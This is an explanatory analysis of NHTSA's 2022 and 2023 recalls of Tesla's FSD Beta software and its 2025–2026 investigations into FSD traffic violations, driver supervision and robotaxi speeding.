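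This could happen at a yellow light. Suppose a car traveling at 40 mph (17.9 m/s) is 53 meters from the stop line, where moderate braking of 3 m/s² would be just enough to stop it. An attentive driver expects the car to brake and realizes it won't only when nothing happens. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to respond, the car covers another 27 meters. It now needs to brake twice as hard, at about 6 m/s², and a driver who notices another car close behind may reasonably decide to let the software run the light. The difficulty is general, because the driver has to notice that the software has failed to do something, and by then there is less time to correct it.

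In an investigation it opened in 2025, NHTSA asked whether unexpected FSD maneuvers "forestall the driver's supervision", according to the copy of the investigation's text in the Center for Auto Safety's *2026 Tesla Model 3*.

Tesla could fairly answer that all Level 2 systems make mistakes, which is why they need a driver. If every mistake that a driver had to correct were a defect, NHTSA could recall every such system on the market. The Autopian came close to accepting that conclusion. It argued that the recall suggested people could not always supervise properly, and that this was the biggest flaw of all Level 2 systems.

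A more workable criterion would be whether an attentive driver normally has enough warning and time to correct the mistake. This would allow some errors but hold the manufacturer responsible for those that leave the driver too little warning or time. It is compatible with NHTSA's 2024 statement that Level 2 systems should be designed to help drivers monitor them and take over if necessary. But NHTSA's 2023 letter did not report whether drivers in the agency's own tests could have intervened in time, so it is hard to tell whether FSD Beta would have met the criterion.

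### Illegal driving and dangerous driving

NHTSA's argument also has a gap, because breaking a traffic rule is not the same as creating a danger. The link between the two probably differs a good deal among the four behaviors. A slow roll through an empty intersection is illegal but may add little risk. Entering late on a yellow light is often legal but can put the car in the path of cross traffic. Going straight from a turn-only lane is usually illegal and misleads other drivers. Slowing late for a lower speed limit may hardly matter on an open road but could be serious outside a school.

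Breaking a traffic law is still useful evidence of a safety risk, because people on the road rely on each other to follow the rules. NHTSA warned in its letter about cars traveling through intersections in an "unlawful or unpredictable manner", and unpredictability is the better reason for concern. Tesla's phrase, "local traffic laws or customs", also took account of what other drivers expect. But a car that obeys the law may surprise other drivers, for example by keeping to the speed limit where most traffic moves 10 mph faster.

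NHTSA published no estimate of how many crashes the violations were likely to cause, which a court would probably have asked for. Tesla might also have argued that people commit the same violations, perhaps more often. This would be a weak defense even if true, because a car whose brakes occasionally fail is defective no matter how badly the average person drives. On the public evidence, NHTSA's case looks fairly good for yellow lights and turn-only lanes, where the car could cross the path of someone who did not expect it. It is less convincing for stop signs, especially if Tesla was right that the cars did stop.

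NHTSA also let owners keep using FSD Beta while they waited for the update, which began to reach cars on March 6, according to Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Improve Certain FSD Beta Driving Operations*. Koopman wrote that he was "shocked" by this and that Tesla should have turned the software off until the update was ready. Owners of recalled cars often keep driving until a repair is available, usually because they need the car, but FSD Beta was optional, and its users could have driven themselves for a few weeks. NHTSA's willingness to wait suggests that it did not consider the danger urgent.

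### Reactions outside Tesla and NHTSA

Musk objected mainly to the word "recall". Vice reported that Tesla's supporters largely mocked the complaints as nitpicking, while critics took them as confirmation that regulators should approve such software before release, as they do in Europe. Senators Markey and Blumenthal, who had questioned Tesla about rolling stops a year earlier, called the recall "long overdue" in *Markey, Blumenthal Joint Statement on Tesla's Recall of Full Self-Driving Beta Software* (2023).

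Some in the industry worried about their own reputation. Visnic (2023), in *Tesla's FSD Recall Impacts AV Industry*, wrote that the recall left "a significant dent in automated driving's credibility". Many of the industry sources he cited saw the recall as proof that Tesla could no longer stay ahead of regulators while hinting that FSD could do more than it did.

Koopman welcomed the fact that calling software "beta" did not exempt it from a recall. But he criticized NHTSA for accepting the Level 2 label, because he considered FSD Beta a public road test of a more highly automated system. On that view, Tesla's customers were acting as test drivers, and Tesla's argument that they supervised the system would depend on whether ordinary owners could do that job.

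The most vocal critic was Dan O'Dowd, founder of The Dawn Project, a campaign against FSD. He had spent $600,000 on a Super Bowl advertisement attacking the software, according to Hetzner. In a press release on the day the recall became public, The Dawn Project (2023) presented the recall as proof that O'Dowd had been right. The recall supported him only in part. The group complained in the same release that the recall did not address two of the campaign's more serious allegations, that FSD ignored the signals of stopped school buses and failed to recognize children in crosswalks.

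O'Dowd also claimed, in CalMatters' *Recall of self-driving Tesla cars doesn't go far enough* (2023), that NHTSA negotiated the recall only after the advertisement. But the advertisement aired on February 12, according to The Dawn Project's *Dawn Project Founder Dan O'Dowd shares concerning new figures*, five days after Tesla decided on the recall and more than two weeks after NHTSA asked for it.

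O'Dowd also had a commercial interest. He runs Green Hills Software, which offers carmakers software for driver assistance and automated driving (Green Hills Software, *Platforms for Automated Driving Systems*). Green Hills Software (2022) also announced that its products were used throughout BMW's electric iX, a competitor to Tesla's cars. That interest is a reason to check his claims against other evidence, but it doesn't make all his demands unreasonable. He wanted NHTSA to test the new software before Tesla released it, and Rajkumar, too, questioned whether the agency would require such testing. NHTSA told Krisher that it works closely with manufacturers on recall remedies "to ensure adequacy".

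## Is a software update a recall, and did the fixes last?

According to Fortune, Musk complained in September 2022, months before the 2023 filing, about the use of the word "recall" for over-the-air updates. He has a point in ordinary English, since the word suggests that the maker is calling cars back, and neither FSD Beta recall required owners to bring their cars in. The word is also a poor guide to severity, because a headline about 362,758 recalled cars could refer to wheels that might break or to software that slows too late for a speed limit sign.

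The law requires companies to notify people of a safety defect and fix it, no matter where the repair happens. Teslarati revised its article on the 2022 recall to clarify that NHTSA's definition of a recall covers problems a software update can fix. Congress could rename the procedure a "safety update" without much harm if companies kept the same duties and couldn't use the new name to avoid them.

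### What a recall adds to an update

The most useful thing a recall adds to a software update is probably the public defect report. Tesla's release notes for FSD Beta 10.10, which Teslarati reproduced, listed the end of rolling stops second among eight changes, just after "smoother fork maneuvers". The notes gave most of the conditions under which the cars had rolled through stops, but omitted the collision risk, the date Tesla introduced the feature and its meetings with NHTSA, all of which appeared in the recall report. NHTSA's letter acknowledging the recall told Tesla that the agency was making the information public.

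Tesla also announced in the same notes that the car could now move into an oncoming lane to get around a stationary obstacle, "when safe to do so". This was arguably riskier than a slow roll through an empty intersection, but Tesla did not have to report it. The recall procedure applies to defects, and a company can add a new maneuver without telling the agency.

Recall letters to owners matter less when the fix is a wireless software update. Tesla planned to mail the 2022 letters on March 28, almost two months after the update was due. It mailed the 2023 letters on April 15, nearly six weeks after that year's update began to reach cars. Many owners must have had the new software before they read about the defect, although a letter could still alert someone whose car had not updated.

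A recall also requires the manufacturer to report how many cars have the remedy. NHTSA can lack this information about an ordinary update, as in its separate investigation of FSD crashes in glare and other conditions that obscure the cameras' view. Tesla had told the agency about software changes meant to address the problem. But according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), as of March 2026 the agency still did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it.

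A manufacturer that fails to notify owners or remedy a defect risks civil penalties, like the fine the trial court imposed on General Motors in "Carburetors". Tesla could reverse an ordinary update in its next release, but if it reversed a recall remedy, NHTSA could argue that the defect was back and that Tesla had not met its obligation to fix it.

If these duties require a company to admit a defect whenever it makes its software safer, the company has a reason to delay improvements or describe them vaguely. The law therefore needs a way to distinguish repairs from improvements.

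### When does an update need a recall?

In October 2021, three months before the rolling-stop recall, NHTSA asked Tesla why it had not issued a recall when it updated Autopilot to better detect emergency vehicles, InsideEVs reported. The agency was already investigating 765,000 Teslas after a series of crashes with such vehicles, most of which happened after dark. In a separate letter, NHTSA objected that Tesla might be limiting what FSD testers could disclose about safety problems. It added that the software was in use on public roads whether or not Tesla called it "beta".

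Whether a software update is a recall depends on whether the earlier version posed an unreasonable risk. Tesla could reasonably say that a better version of a program does not make the old one defective, since software companies improve their products all the time. But when a company changes its software while the government is investigating the kind of crash the change addresses, the change looks much like a repair. The company usually has the best evidence about the risk, but it also has a commercial reason to decide that the risk was not unreasonable.

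NHTSA has since routinely asked in its inquiries whether a software update should be a recall. In a December 2025 letter about traffic violations by FSD, the agency told Tesla to list every related change to the software, including any it might release within the next 120 days. For each one, Tesla had to state whether it intended to file a recall and, if not, give its technical or legal reasons. This makes Tesla take a position that NHTSA can challenge, though it doesn't settle which updates count as recalls.

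### How Tesla delivered the two remedies

| | 2022 recall | 2023 recall |
|---|---|---|
| Remedy | Disable the rolling stop | Improve four driving behaviors |
| Start of rollout | Early February 2022 (planned) | March 6, 2023 |
| Promise to keep the remedy in later releases | In the recall report | In a footnote to the release notes |
| Measurable standard | The function is off | None |
| Completion rate | 100 percent | 96.5 percent |

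The completion rates come from NHTSA data on the two recalls, with the 2023 recall's data as of May 2026. Recalls that need a workshop visit usually have much lower completion rates, so over-the-air delivery has a safety advantage. The 2023 fix had not reached about 12,700 cars, or 3.5 percent. Some may have older hardware, since Tesla said when the rollout began that the remedy was not yet available for vehicles with NVIDIA's Tegra processor. Others may have been off the road or out of reach of a network.

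Tesla removed the feature that rolled through stop signs in 2022, but this did not guarantee that the car would always stop. Nedelea (2022), in *Tesla Driver Says FSD Ran A Stop Sign*, described a Model 3 owner who said that, months after the recall, FSD Beta had rolled through a stop sign in front of a police officer. The owner got a ticket, and his lawyer could not get the stop-sign charge dropped. The owner had not saved the footage, and when he returned to the same place, the car stopped completely every time.

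One unrecorded incident is weak evidence, but it suggests that the software could have failed to stop by mistake even without the rolling-stop feature. NHTSA's concern in January 2023 about incomplete stops also suggests this, although Tesla described that problem as stops too brief to notice. The 2022 remedy probably lasted in the narrow sense that Tesla kept the feature off, but within a year NHTSA was again questioning how Tesla's cars behaved at stop signs.

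Before the 2023 update was ready, Tesla stopped giving FSD Beta to new users. Hetzner (2023), in *Tesla halts rollout of self-driving tech ahead of Investor Day*, reported that Tesla had confirmed the pause. Automotive News Europe's *Tesla pauses rollout of driving-assist software* (2023) reported that it applied to customers who had opted in but had not yet received the software. InsideEVs noted that NHTSA does not seem to have required the pause. It was a sensible precaution, but it was odd that hundreds of thousands of existing users could keep driving with the defective software while a customer who had paid $15,000 and was still waiting could not try it.

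Tesla's promise about later releases was weaker in 2023. Its 2022 recall report stated that the disablement would "carry forward". The 2023 report made no such commitment, though Tesla did add a footnote to its description of the release notes, saying that the remedy would carry over to all later releases containing FSD Beta. It is hard to know what that required. Anyone can check whether a function is still off, but without a measured standard, nobody outside Tesla could show that the company had broken its promise if a later version handled yellow lights worse than the remedied one.

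NHTSA does not appear to have published any test of the 2023 update. For the later Autopilot recall, 23V-838, NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars as remedied by the end of 2025. That completion rate does not show whether the update works, and autoevolution reported that NHTSA opened a query in 2024 to examine that question.

### The 2025 investigation of traffic violations

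On October 7, 2025, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE25012, into traffic violations by cars using FSD. It covered an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles with either FSD Beta or FSD (Supervised), as the software was later named. The agency had 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. The table shows the main allegations listed in NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025). Some incidents are counted in more than one row. The company crash reports come from a standing order that requires manufacturers to report certain crashes involving driver assistance.

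| Alleged violation | Complaints | Company crash reports | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running or misreading a red light | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entering an opposing lane or turning the wrong way | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Going straight from a turn-only lane, or turning from a through lane | 6 | 4 | 1 |

The last row includes one of the four behaviors in the 2023 recall. The other two kinds of violation are more serious than most of what that recall covered. In all six company reports about red lights, the car entered the intersection and collided with other vehicles, and four of the crashes caused injuries. At least some of the cars had apparently stopped for the light and then driven on while it was still red.

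Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which led NHTSA to think the problem might be repeatable. NHTSA understood that Tesla had since taken action there. The public would not have heard about a local fix like this without an investigation.

By December 3, the total had reached 80, made up of 62 complaints, 14 company crash reports and 4 media reports. NHTSA also extended its definition of the alleged defect to violations at railroad crossings, where it had said in October that similar behavior might occur.

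### Can a sudden maneuver defeat supervision?

NHTSA began PE25012 by accepting much of Tesla's position, describing FSD as a Level 2 system whose driver remains fully responsible, including for obeying traffic law. It then asked whether some of the software's actions "forestall the driver's supervision" when they happen unexpectedly. Even a driver who meets every duty Tesla imposes may be unable to intervene if the car gives no sign of what it is about to do.

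The two main kinds of violation differ in how easily a driver can correct them. Suppose a car waiting at a red light starts to move, accelerating at 2 m/s². A driver who brakes after 1.5 seconds, at 5 m/s², can stop it within about 3.2 meters, often before it reaches cross traffic. Supervision could work well here, provided the driver has not relaxed because the car had already stopped. Now suppose a car traveling at 40 mph moves into the path of an oncoming car at the same speed. The gap between them shrinks by about 54 meters in the same 1.5 seconds, and the driver has to steer back as well as brake. These figures are illustrative, but they show why NHTSA was interested in lane changes that gave the driver little notice or opportunity to intervene.

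In its December letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for the evidence needed to decide such cases. For each crash, Tesla had to assess whether an attentive driver could have intervened adequately, and supply a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation. The timeline had to include what the car perceived, what it planned to do, what it showed the driver and how the driver responded. The agency had published nothing comparable about the four behaviors in 2023.

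The agency also treated poor warning as a possible defect in itself. Its definition covers both maneuvers that may violate traffic law and failures to give the driver "accurate, conspicuous, and timely" indications of what the software is about to do. Tesla might therefore offer earlier warnings as a remedy, without improving how the car drives. Warnings would help only if they came early enough and were rare enough for drivers to take them seriously. They also could not cover errors the software fails to detect, such as a misread red light.

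Tesla's answers were due on January 19, 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) moved the deadline for most of them to February 23. Tesla said it still had 8,313 records to review by hand, although many of its keyword matches had nothing to do with traffic violations. After that review, it expected to analyze only ten relevant incidents a week and to ask for a second extension.

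It is unclear whether NHTSA had closed or upgraded PE25012, its investigation into FSD's traffic violations, by December 2026. In March 2026 the agency upgraded a separate investigation, into poor visibility, to an engineering analysis, but that upgrade has no bearing on whether the traffic violations amount to a defect.

### Did the 2023 remedy fail?

The 2025 reports of cars going straight from turn-only lanes suggest that the 2023 remedy may have failed, but they do not prove it. Tesla had promised only that the car would signal this maneuver, so a car that went straight with its indicator on would have behaved as Tesla described. Failure to signal would be clearer evidence against the remedy, but NHTSA did not say in its summary whether the cars signaled.

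In 2024, with version 12, Tesla also replaced most of its hand-written code for city driving with a neural network trained on video. The 2023 update had adjusted particular decisions, so a similar mistake by the new system could have an entirely different cause. The difference does not help a driver whose car still goes straight where it should turn, but it matters for deciding whether the original repair was inadequate or a later release brought the problem back.

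PE25012 also covers almost eight times as many cars as the 2023 recall. If each car had the same small chance of generating a report, the number of reports would rise about eightfold even if the software had not changed. The comparison is rough because the larger figure covers every Tesla that has ever had FSD. NHTSA asked Tesla separately about purchases, subscriptions and free trials, and some of those owners may hardly have used it.

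A better measure is violations per mile or per intersection. In a June 2026 letter, Senators Markey and Blumenthal complained that NHTSA does not require manufacturers to report fleet sizes or miles driven along with crashes (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). They also wanted companies to report traffic violations that did not cause a crash. NHTSA asked Tesla for monthly FSD mileage in PE25012, which should let it calculate some rates, but neither NHTSA nor Tesla had published a comparable rate in 2023.

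The 80 reports could overstate or understate the problem. Publicity about the investigation probably encouraged more owners to complain, which may explain part of the increase since October. But a driver who brakes in time may never tell NHTSA, and in the poor-visibility investigation the agency concluded that limits in Tesla's internal data could have led to under-reporting of crashes. The reports are enough to justify an investigation and to show that the 2023 recall did not permanently stop FSD from using lanes illegally, but they are not enough to tell whether the software was getting better or worse.

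### Speeding, by choice and without a driver

The same month that NHTSA opened PE25012, it contacted Tesla about "Mad Max", a more aggressive FSD profile. Some drivers had reported on social media that cars using it could exceed the speed limit. Shepardson reports in *Agency Questions Tesla About 'Mad Max' Driver Assistance Mode* that Tesla had reposted a message that described the mode as weaving "through traffic at an incredible pace" and recommended it to people running late. NHTSA said it was gathering information and that the person behind the wheel was fully responsible for obeying traffic law.

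"Mad Max" is more like the rolling stop than the faults in the 2023 recall, because Tesla deliberately offered a more aggressive way of driving. Templeton's comparison with cruise control fits poorly if the software sets how far above the limit the car goes, since the driver has then chosen a driving style rather than a speed. NHTSA's statement about responsibility does not rule out a defect, since the agency also held drivers responsible in 2022 and 2023 and obtained recalls both times.

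Tesla cannot cite driver supervision as a defense for cars that have no driver. On September 23, 2026, NHTSA received a petition alleging that Tesla's driverless taxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones, and on October 9 it began to evaluate the claim. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) on the petition estimated that it concerned 1,000 Model Y and Cybercab vehicles. The evidence was only one complaint and three social media reports, with no crashes. Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026) reported in mid-October that the agency had not decided whether to grant the petition. If the reports are accurate, the taxis have a problem similar to one in the 2023 recall, although nobody has shown that the cause is the same.

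Waymo's recalls show how such cases may develop when no human is supervising. The company recalled its driving software twice in 2025, in May after its cars had hit gates and chains at low speed, and in December after they had passed stopped school buses. NHTSA had opened an investigation into the school-bus incidents late that year, and the National Transportation Safety Board began its own several months later. Waymo could not argue that a driver should have braked, so the dispute was mainly about how the software drove. Waymo also runs its own fleet, which makes letters to owners largely pointless. The public defect report matters more, because passengers and other road users do not receive release notes.
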